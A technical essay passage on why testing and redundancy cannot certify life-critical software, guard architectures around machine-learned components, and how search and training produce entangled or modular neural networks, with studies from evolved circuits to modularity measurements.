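Fixing faults as they appear does not make life-critical software reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They calculated that, if the trend continued, its makers would have to remove 23 bugs before its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fell to one in a billion, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

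Dividing the system into parts helps if the parts are simple enough for people to understand, prove correct or test exhaustively, because that provides a kind of evidence that trials cannot. Division by itself does not reduce the number of trials needed. If three parts all have to work, each may have only a third of the failure rate allowed for the whole system, so each needs three times as many trials.

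Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined a design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, they could expect only about n more. A new aircraft type might need evidence for 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, when few of the planes are flying. Engineers who were already confident in the design would need 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second year, and so on.

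### Redundancy and shared failures

Redundancy seems to offer another way out. Instead of one very reliable program, engineers could have separate teams write three moderately reliable ones to the same specification, run all three, and accept the majority answer. The system then fails only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, that happens with probability

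3p² − 2p³

which is about 3p² when p is small. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails once in a million runs, so the majority fails three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours.

Independence here means that the failure of one program makes the failure of another no more likely. Suppose instead that a share s of each program's failures comes from inputs that defeat all three. The majority then fails with probability of about sp + 3((1 − s)p)². For programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs, the results are:

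| Share of failures common to all three programs | Majority failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |
| All | 1,000 |

Shared failures matter more when the programs are more reliable. If each program fails once in a million runs and 1% of those failures are shared, the majority vote fails over 3,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Testers also cannot establish that the share of failures common to the programs is small enough. Butler and Finelli considered programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the majority would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If shared failures instead occurred once in ten million hours, about 300 times as often, a 100-year test would most likely reveal none, and the testers might conclude that the programs failed independently.

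Where failures are common enough to count, experiments have found that separately written programs fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers from two universities worked without contact on the same missile-interceptor specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

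The coding agents' programs did not fail independently either. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Programs in different languages, written by agents from different companies, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful.

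One program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group can usually outvote it. Another 18 programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures each. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, every group with at least two of them would fail on those inputs too. That is 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups, which gives an average of 131 failures per group, the same average that Ron and colleagues found. On this reading, voting removed almost all the failures unique to one program but almost none of the shared ones.

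Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming problems and found that the programs did not fail independently. Majority votes among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of that possible gain. Shared failures were also more pronounced on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup would be most useful.

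These experiments concern ordinary programs, some of them written by AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of neural networks that interpret camera images are generally more reliable than single networks. But they see no feasible way to confirm that the networks in a group fail independently. They also see no strong reason to believe it, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, and the taxi dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included such an event.

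### Guards around learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby argue against relying on machine learning in critical systems. Testing alone cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and redundancy cannot make up the difference, so engineers must already have good reason to think that the system contains few or no faults. This requires a nearly complete understanding of how its critical parts work and interact. They write that such understanding is considered infeasible for machine learning, because training develops a network's inner workings experimentally, from a limited set of examples, and the result is opaque. They mention research that links clusters of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but judge it still some way from the understanding they require. Their objection that networks are opaque would be weaker if researchers could divide a trained network into parts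 that they understood.

They propose trusting the learned components as little as possible and putting simpler, conventionally engineered parts around them as guards. Engineers of critical systems already separate the parts responsible for safety from the rest, so that the parts needing the strongest evidence are small. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The other two reduce how often it has to act, because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

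Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar architectures for systems such as self-driving cars. Learned perception builds a model of the car's surroundings, and a learned action system uses the model to plan actions. A first guard checks each planned action for safety against the same model. Its protection is limited because if perception misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the model, and the guard will approve a path straight through them. A backup guard therefore uses no learned components, and the safety claim depends on this guard alone. It might use radar and conventional software to brake just before a collision.

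They recommend having several different perception systems contribute to the model, which should reduce how often the backup has to intervene. They also recommend adding a detector that recognises the driving situation, such as heavy traffic or an open motorway, and selects a backup guard designed for it. Both the detector and the backup guards need strong evidence that they work, which is easier to get for such narrow tasks.

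This arrangement depends on a clean boundary around the learned part, regardless of how that part works inside. The boundary is easy to draw for a drone that must stay within a fixed area, because conventional navigation equipment can check the drone's position and conventional guidance can turn it back. It is harder to draw for a car, because a guard without learned perception gets only crude information about the road. Such a guard may brake for no good reason or miss dangers that braking would not prevent. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby expect still less assurance for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, because a guard must be designed to prevent specific outcomes and the possible uses are too varied to list.

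### Correct parts in an unsafe system

A guard can also create a danger even when it and the main system both work as specified. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. If a lorry is following closely, it may hit the car.

Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment, made such cases central to her theory of accidents. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, and that parts which all work as specified can still interact in unsafe ways. Bloomfield and Rushby call accidents of this kind system failures. Their examples include Three Mile Island, the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, though a faulty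 part set off some such accidents.

Leveson's method for finding these dangers in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including human operators and managers. For every command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could lead to harm. Researchers applied the method to a prescription-monitoring system based on machine learning and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found social and technical hazards that nobody had recognised before.

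Her objection means that we cannot conclude a system is safe just because every part passed its tests. It does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning, whose conclusion is about the parts running together. But that conclusion covers only the property someone chose to prove, under the assumptions they wrote down. In the car example, P covered a stationary obstacle ahead but not the lorry behind. Bloomfield and Rushby think that identifying the assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering it. They expect AI to make this harder, because systems that can use language become involved in people's work and social lives in ways that designers do not foresee.

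Analysts still need identifiable parts to study how parts interact. In a conventional car, they can apply Leveson's method to the commands that pass between the sensor, the brakes and the driver. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, they can study how it interacts with the driver and the road, but they have no diagram of what happens between the image and the brakes unless someone finds separate functions inside the network.

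## Why search leaves functions entangled

Search can find a system that works but does not divide into parts. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an extreme case from the mid-1990s, a circuit he evolved on a real chip.

### Thompson's circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that software can rewire. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and performs a simple logical operation on the signals it receives. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits specified the connections and operations of those 100 cells.

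The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while the 1 kHz wave takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

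The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49, giving higher-scoring strings more offspring. It often spliced two parents together, and it made an average of 2.7 random changes to each of the 49. Testing one circuit took five seconds, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

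None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because their score measured only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Like Simon's silent safe, that score gave no sign of partial success.

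Thompson then tried to identify the cells the final circuit used. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He narrowed this down with a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and undid any change that lowered performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no path to the output. One of these had an output that led nowhere, yet fixing the cell at a constant value severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

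The automatic test also missed some cells that mattered. Fixing any one of these cells, which were in a corner, had too small an effect for the test to detect, but fixing all of them noticeably harmed performance. Thompson had to check them by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. An ablation study that removes units one at a time can miss a function for the same reason.

The circuit depended on its surroundings too. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that the chip had experienced during the search, when its case was at around 31 °C. At 43 °C the output for the faster tone dropped to zero a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the slower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the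 population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance.

Thompson explained that a person could not design such a circuit on paper, because they would need equations for how every piece of metal and silicon interacts. Human designers therefore have to work with modules, but a search that measures only the output does not. The circuit's lack of modularity did not surprise Thompson, since nothing in his encoding favoured modules.

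A neural network running as software has no stray electromagnetic effects. Its units influence one another only through connections that appear in its code, so in this respect it is easier to study than Thompson's chip. But ordinary training, like his search, scores only the output.

### Two networks with the same function

A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs shows why such a score can fail to favour separate parts. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the network's task is to copy each input to the matching output.

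In the separate network, each hidden unit copies one input and each output copies one hidden unit. In the mixed network, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ combine the inputs x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) / √2

The outputs y₁ and y₂ combine the hidden units in the same way:

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂) / √2 = x₁ and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / √2 = x₂

The mixed network is the earlier sum-and-difference network with its weights evened out. Both give the right answer for every input. The table compares them for the inputs 3 and 1.

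| | Separate network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the hidden units | 3 and 1 | 2.83 and 1.41 |
| Outputs | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Outputs with the first hidden unit set to zero | 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Outputs with the second hidden unit set to zero | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |

Removing a hidden unit from the separate network destroys one output and spares the other. In the mixed network, it changes both.

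A loss that depends only on the outputs is zero for both networks. Engineers often add a penalty on the weights, most commonly the sum of their squares, but this is also the same for both networks. The separate network has four weights of 1 and four of zero, so its squares add up to 4. The mixed network has eight weights of size 1/√2, so its squares also add up to 4. A penalty on the sum of absolute values favours the separate network, because its total is 4 and the mixed network's is about 5.66.

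Between the two networks lies a continuous range of others. For any angle θ, let the hidden units be

h₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and h₂ = x₁ sin θ − x₂ cos θ

and let the outputs combine them by the same formulas. The network still copies its inputs exactly, and its squared weights still add up to 4. At θ = 0 each hidden unit serves one output, and at 45° the mixing is complete. Along this range both the loss and the squared penalty are flat, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards separation, and where it ends up depends on the random starting weights. Only four angles in the full circle separate the functions. An angle picked at random has a 1 in 45 chance of being within one degree of any of them. With 100 hidden units instead of two, there are 4,950 independent directions in which to turn them, and an accidental separation becomes vanishingly unlikely.

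The sum of absolute weights along the same range is 4 × (|cos θ| + |sin θ|). This sum is lowest at the four separating angles and rises on either side, so penalizing it adds a gradient that turns the units towards separation.

### What nonlinear units change

The argument is weaker for most neural networks because their units are nonlinear. Suppose each hidden unit turns negative values into zero. For the inputs 1 and 3, the mixed network's second hidden unit now holds zero instead of −1.41, so the outputs are 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. The separate network still copies 1 and 3 correctly. Rotating the hidden units can now change the outputs, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit individually.

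On some tasks, rectified linear units work better when each handles a separate input. For example, a network with two inputs might need two outputs, each equal to its own input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Two hidden units can do this exactly if each handles one input, but not if one holds the sum of the inputs and the other holds the difference.

With more units, however, the free choice returns. Any number x equals max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), so a pair of nonlinear units can carry one number without loss. Four hidden units can carry x₁ and x₂ in two such pairs, or carry their sum and difference instead. Both networks copy every input correctly, and each has squared weights that add up to 8. The absolute weights add up to 8 in the first network and about 11.3 in the second. Transformer layers also pass information through a shared list of numbers, to which each layer adds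 its results. No nonlinear function acts on the entries of that list one by one. Nonlinear units therefore remove only some of the freedom to mix functions.

### Why entanglement can be efficient

The mixed solutions discussed so far are just as good as the separate ones, but mixed solutions can also be better. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) observe in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that simulated evolution almost always yields systems that nobody can decompose, because non-modular solutions greatly outnumber modular ones and usually score higher. Even a simulation that starts from a modular solution soon loses its modularity, because so many possible changes would connect one module to another that at least one of them nearly always raises the score.

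Superposition is one way a network can benefit from mixing features in the same units. Suppose a network has to record three features of its input, such as whether a picture contains a dog, a boat or a bicycle, but has only two units. It could give two of the features a unit each and drop the third, or it could represent all three as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane formed by the two units.

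To read off a feature, the next layer measures how far the units' combined value points in that feature's direction, and turns negative results into zero. If only the dog feature is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1. The other two readings would be −0.5 but become zero, so all three are correct. If a dog and a boat are both present, they partly cancel, and the readings for "dog" and "boat" are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, every reading is zero.

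Sharing reduces error only when the features are rare enough. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, they seldom coincide, and the average squared error per picture is about 0.00015. A network that drops one feature instead has an error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature appears in half of all pictures, sharing gives an error of 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from dropping one.

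Larger networks have much more room for features to share units. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so reading a feature along one typically picks up only about 3% of a feature stored along the other. A layer of 1,000 units can therefore hold many more than 1,000 rare features with little interference.

Superposition is harder to undo than the mixing in the two-unit networks, where rotating the axes by the correct angle would put one function on each axis. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so no rotation gives every feature its own axis. Ablating a unit also gives a confusing result. If the dog's direction lies along the first unit and an experimenter sets the second unit to zero, a dog still gives a reading of 1 for "dog", but a boat gives a reading of 0.25 for both "boat" and "bicycle".

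Networks can also save units by using one piece of computation for several purposes. If ten functions all need the same 20 units of edge detection, ten separate copies would take 200 units, while a shared copy would take 20. Sharing doesn't have to entangle the functions. In the payroll program, the tax part and the printing part could both call one rounding function, which would itself be a module. The functions become entangled if the shared units also contain some computation specific to each function, so that adjusting them for one function disturbs the other nine.

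Efficiency does not fully explain entanglement. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce networks that are wasteful as well as entangled. They hypothesize that a trained network often splits a single concept into several disconnected copies, which it uses in different contexts and mixes up with unrelated functions. They compare such a network to a program full of copied and pasted code.

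Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. A small neural network produces each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. The researchers took a bred network that draws a skull and trained another network to draw the same image using ordinary gradient descent. A unit's values across all the pixels also form a picture, so they could see what every unit contributed. Units in the bred network often showed recognisable features, while those in the trained network looked like disorganised patchworks. Changing a particular weight in the bred network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, whereas weight changes in the trained network mostly distorted the image.

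The comparison shows that two networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside, and that ordinary training does not reliably find the tidier one. Each of these networks draws a single image, which Kumar and colleagues call a toy domain, so the comparison does not show how common the problem is in large models. They expect similar results from evolutionary algorithms that pursue one fixed objective, and do not blame gradient descent itself. The bred networks, by contrast, had no fixed objective, and people kept choosing images that led to interesting variations.

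### Parts that adapt to one another

When two parts are trained together, each can adapt to the other's peculiarities. Consider a network with two layers of one weight each, so that its output is w₁w₂x, and suppose the output should be 6 when the input x is 1. The loss fixes only the product of the weights, and the slope of the loss for each weight depends on the current value of the other. One training run might therefore end with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and another with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2. Both networks give the correct output, but combining the first layer of one with the second layer of the other would give 2 × 2 = 4 or 3 × 3 = 9.

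In a larger system whose parts were trained together, improving one part can make the whole system worse. Suppose engineers train a car's distance estimator and its brake controller end to end, and the estimator reads 10% too high. The error does no harm if the controller learns to divide the readings by 1.1. But if someone later installs an accurate estimator, the controller will treat a distance of 55 metres as 50 and brake too early.

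This kind of dependence also appears when engineers continue training a network on part of its task. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) is a study of networks' tendency to forget old abilities as they learn new ones. Lehman and Stanley point out that some networks with equal losses are much easier to extend than others.

One test task is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a V. An engineer can build a network that computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) and multiplies the result by one weight, k. Changing k makes both arms of the V steeper or flatter together. A network that learns the V from examples usually has no single weight that does this, and its weights affect different parts of the curve in unrelated ways.

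Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network to change the slope for positive inputs and then change it back, repeating the cycle many times. They measured the error on the negative inputs, which the networks never saw during these cycles. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. A similar test on images, using networks from Picbreeder, gave a similar result.

In the hand-built network, the weight k affects both arms of the V because it stores their symmetry, a single fact, in one place. Parnas's line-storage module likewise contained the one decision about memory layout. A good division keeps together the things that should change together, even when that looks like coupling, so the networks with the fewest connections between parts are not necessarily the easiest to change.

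The advantage has limits. Lehman and Stanley chose changes that the hand-built network could make without breaking the symmetry. When they required too large a change of slope at once, gradient descent could still damage the network's structure. People also had to build or breed the well-organised networks, although training new networks to imitate their internal representations reduced forgetting too.

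### Goals that vary in a modular way

Search does produce modules under some conditions. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported one such condition, which they called modularly varying goals. The task changes from time to time, but each new task combines the same sub-tasks differently.

One series of simulations evolved logic circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuit received four inputs, x, y, w and z. One goal was

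(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal replaced the AND with an OR. Under the first goal alone, evolution typically produced a compact circuit that nobody could divide into parts, with ten gates in the example that Kashtan and colleagues give. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the result was a circuit of 11 gates with three modules. Two of the modules computed the XORs, and the third combined their answers by AND or OR. After each switch, evolution had to rewire only a few connections.

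The modular circuit needs one more gate, which is why evolution under a fixed goal selects against it. Changing the goal offsets this disadvantage by favoring circuits that can adapt with few changes. Switching goals also made evolution faster, especially on harder tasks. The speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time a task takes under a fixed goal, so a task that takes 100 times as long has a speedup about 25 times as large. Goals that change at random usually bring no such benefit and only disrupt the search.

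Kashtan and colleagues built a simpler model to show how this can happen. Two inputs, v₁ and v₂, determine two outputs through four weights, without hidden units:

u₁ = a₁₁v₁ + a₁₂v₂ and u₂ = a₂₁v₁ + a₂₂v₂

The score falls as the squared error grows and, to a much smaller extent, as the sum of the squared weights grows. Under the first goal, inputs of 1 and 1 must give outputs of 1 and 1. For the first output, any weights that satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 will do. The squared weights add up to 1 when all four weights are ½, but to 2 in the modular solution, where a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1 and the others are zero, so the penalty on weights favours mixing.

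Under the second goal, inputs of 1 and −1 must give outputs of 1 and −1, which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy each goal alone, but only a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0 satisfy both. The first output then depends only on the first input and, by the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input. As the goals alternate, the weights move towards each goal's line of solutions in turn and approach the point where the lines cross. If the goals stop alternating, the weights drift back to the mixed solution.

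The model also accounts for the speed. Under a fixed goal and a penalty of strength ε, the weights move onto the line of solutions at a rate of 4 + 2ε, then along it at a rate of only 2ε. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 4.02 and 0.02. If the two goals alternate very fast, the average rate is 2 + 2ε, or 2.02, in every direction, about 100 times the slower rate under a fixed goal.

Under a single goal, a penalty on absolute weights would not favour the modular solution over the equal mixture, because the penalty is 2 for both. Kashtan and colleagues found that absolute penalties lead to similar conclusions. The same penalty did favour separation in the two-unit networks above, because the task fixed the output for every input and only the hidden units could vary. Here, the single goal does not determine the function.

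The solvable model is limited for the same reason. Fast switching amounts to training on both examples together, which determines the function. The mixed two-unit network already computes that function, so it satisfies both goals, and switching between them would not push it to separate its hidden units. The logic circuits are better evidence about internal parts, because the function they had to compute did change while its sub-tasks stayed the same.

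Varying goals do not always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, but modularity did not arise spontaneously. No combination of settings increased it, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. An earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner did evolve modules, but it presented its two partly overlapping targets at once instead of in turn, and it represented genes as discrete switches.

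*Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produced modules when mutations multiplied the strength of an interaction by a random number, but not when they added one. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak. An interaction of 0.01 stays close to zero when multiplied, whereas addition changes it by as much as it would change a strong interaction. Gradient descent adds its steps to the weights, so it may not behave like multiplicative mutation.

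### A cost on connections

Wiring in biological networks takes material and energy, and it delays signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether the pressure to limit wiring could by itself make modules evolve while the task stays fixed.

Clune and colleagues simulated a retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to detect whether both sides contained one. The task divides into two because a network can process each side separately and then combine the results. The networks had three hidden layers of up to eight, four and two units. The researchers ran 50 trials of each kind, each evolving a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

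In half of the trials, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network answered correctly. In the rest, shorter total wiring also counted, though it influenced selection only a quarter of the time. The main results were:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
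| One unit solves each side perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The wiring cost also improved performance, possibly because smaller networks have fewer connections to adjust. To see why modules did not evolve without the cost, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found perfect networks across the whole range of modularity, so selecting for performance alone did not favor modular ones. But below a certain wiring cost, the perfect networks were modular.

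Several controls narrow down the cause. Counting the connections instead of measuring their length and shuffling the positions of the inputs both gave similar results. Replacing the cost with a random number did not help. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not help either, and it did not reduce the number of connections. Selection evidently restored the lost connections unless it also favored having fewer.

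Next, they took networks that performed perfectly and changed the task from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the task changed from "either side" to "both sides", the medians were 12 and 222.5. The connection cost stayed in force during adaptation, so these results do not isolate the effect of the existing modules. Still, they point in the same direction as the varying-goal experiments, and here the modules appeared before the task had ever changed. Combining a connection cost with varying goals led to even higher modularity.

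A network can have a higher Q without having found the real divisions of its task. On a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, penalizing connections still raised modularity, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. On the divisible task, 44% of the trials with this penalty failed to put the left and right inputs in different modules. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) adds that in gene networks, sparse connections strengthen the modularity that other pressures produce. Pressure for few connections may therefore help most when the task already rewards a division.

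These experiments evolved networks of a few dozen units instead of training them by gradient descent. The nearest equivalents in modern neural networks are weight penalties and training that keeps most weights at zero.

### Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

Some of these findings seem to support a more general doubt about modularity. On this view, neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like economies or ecosystems, with many interacting components that adapt to their surroundings and to each other. Standard engineering methods are not enough to control such systems. If a city builds a road to relieve congestion, for instance, the road attracts more drivers and the congestion returns. Proponents of this view hold that modularity would make these systems easier to control, but that interactions and feedback make it almost impossible to achieve. Even if a designer divides the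 system into modules, the parts adapt until they influence each other across the boundaries, much as branches of the American government have found ways to extend their powers.

The description fits training well. Weights adapt to one another, and in the simulations that started with modules, pressure for performance eroded the boundaries until the modules were lost. Redundancy can also mislead experimenters. If a network holds two copies of a function, disabling one may change nothing, which can make the disabled part look irrelevant.

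The comparison with a city is weaker once training has finished. If the weights are fixed, removing a unit does not change the other units' weights, whereas drivers adjust to a new road. Researchers can also restore the unit and repeat the test from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a city. Feedback returns if engineers retrain the network or users change what they ask of it, but it passes through known channels, such as training data and user requests, which people can monitor or restrict.

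Feedback does not rule out modularity either. Heat flows both ways between the rooms of Simon's building, yet the rooms stay nearly independent for hours. Calling a system complex does not establish how strongly its parts interact. The example of the American government is also incomplete, because showing that the separation of powers failed would require a comparison with a government that never separated them.

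"Almost impossible" is also too strong, because search produced modules in the evolved circuits and retina networks once conditions favoured them, without anyone drawing the boundaries. The weaker claim, that standard engineering methods are not enough by themselves, is better supported. If an engineer imposes a modular layout and then trains only for performance, nothing in the training favours keeping the parts separate. Controlling such a system therefore includes choosing what the search rewards and the conditions it runs under. Thompson planned to do this for his circuit by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would no longer be selected.

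## Whether trained neural networks contain modules

Some researchers look for modules in a trained network by grouping its units according to the strength of their connections. Others search for a small part of the network that can do one task on its own, or remove units and record which abilities get worse. What they find depends heavily on the method and on what they count as a separate function. The early studies used small networks, but two studies from 2026 tested language models, the largest of which had 123 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers).

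### Clusters in the weights

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues looked for modules using only the weights. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify small pictures, then gradually removed 90% of the weights as training continued. They treated each pruned network as a graph in which the strength of a connection is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the units into four groups, aiming to keep strong connections inside the groups.

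Their score takes the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group and adds up the four shares. A score of 2 means that on average half of a group's connection weight leaves it, and lower scores mean a more modular network. Because pruning lowers the score of any network, they compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The table gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

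| Pictures | Trained | Shuffled | Trained with dropout | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.0% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| Clothing | 47.0% | 49.8% | 43.2% | 50.3% |
| Animals and vehicles | 51.5% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 49.9% |

Without dropout, seven of the ten networks trained on digits and all ten trained on clothing were more modular than all their shuffled copies. Of the ten trained on animals and vehicles, only one was more modular than all its copies, and five were less modular than all of theirs. With dropout, 29 of the 30 networks were more modular than all their copies. This was surprising because dropout should encourage units to spread their connections widely.

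Most of the clustering came from sparsity. Before training, about 57% to 61% of a group's connection weight went to neurons outside the group. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on random pictures with random labels, which the networks could not learn, pruning still lowered this share to 52%, about the same as in the shuffled copies. When the random dataset was small enough to memorize, the share fell to 47%. Learning therefore seems to add a little modularity, but they describe even their trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

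The size of a weight is also an imperfect guide to its influence. If a unit turns negative values into zero, multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the clustering score but not what the network computes. The group has since replaced this paper with two others, one of them about specialization.

Clusters in the weights do not reliably correspond to functions. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, described earlier, two of the three measures of specialization rose only when less than about 1% of each half's connections led to the other half. In the most modular networks in the table, the share was 43%. The comparison is rough because Béna and Goodman counted connections between two halves, while Filan and colleagues weighed connections between four groups. Still, if large networks behave like Béna and Goodman's small ones, clusters this weak provide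 almost no information about function.

### Subnetworks found with masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then learned a mask for each subtask, with one on-off switch per weight. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep performance on the subtask high while turning off as many weights as possible. The weights that stayed on formed a subnetwork for that subtask, and they could check which weights two subtasks shared.

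Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add two separate pairs of numbers. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice, but the network learned largely separate weights for the two additions. The researchers concluded that common neural networks fail to reuse parts even when the same function is needed in two places. Such a network may have specialized parts, but correcting how it adds would require finding and correcting every copy.

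A mask shows that some of the weights are enough for a subtask, but not that the full network uses them for it. Learning a mask means searching through an enormous number of subnetworks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou et al., 2019) found masks that let a network with random, untrained weights recognise most handwritten digits, so the ability must have come from the choice of which weights to keep. Masks can also miss weights, because if a network has two copies of a function, the pressure to switch weights off favours a mask that keeps only one.

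In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) added an ablation. They trained networks on tasks that combine two subtasks, such as judging both whether one shape is inside another and whether two shapes touch. They learned a mask that picked out a subnetwork for one subtask, removed that subnetwork from the full network, and tested the rest on both subtasks. Often the remaining network did poorly on the subtask whose weights had been removed but could still do the other. This is better evidence than a mask alone because it shows that the full network depended on those weights for that subtask. However, the result did not hold in every network, and the researchers had to decide in advance which subtasks to look for.

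### Combinations of units

In their October 2026 study, Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity, which differ in how far one has to look beyond single units to find separate functions. In unit-level modularity, the two functions use different units. In orthogonal modularity, they use different combinations of units that a rotation can reveal, as with the sum and difference in the two-unit network described earlier. In linear modularity, the combinations need not be at right angles to each other. For example, if one unit holds a and another holds a + b, no rotation separates the two numbers, but subtracting the first unit from the second recovers b.

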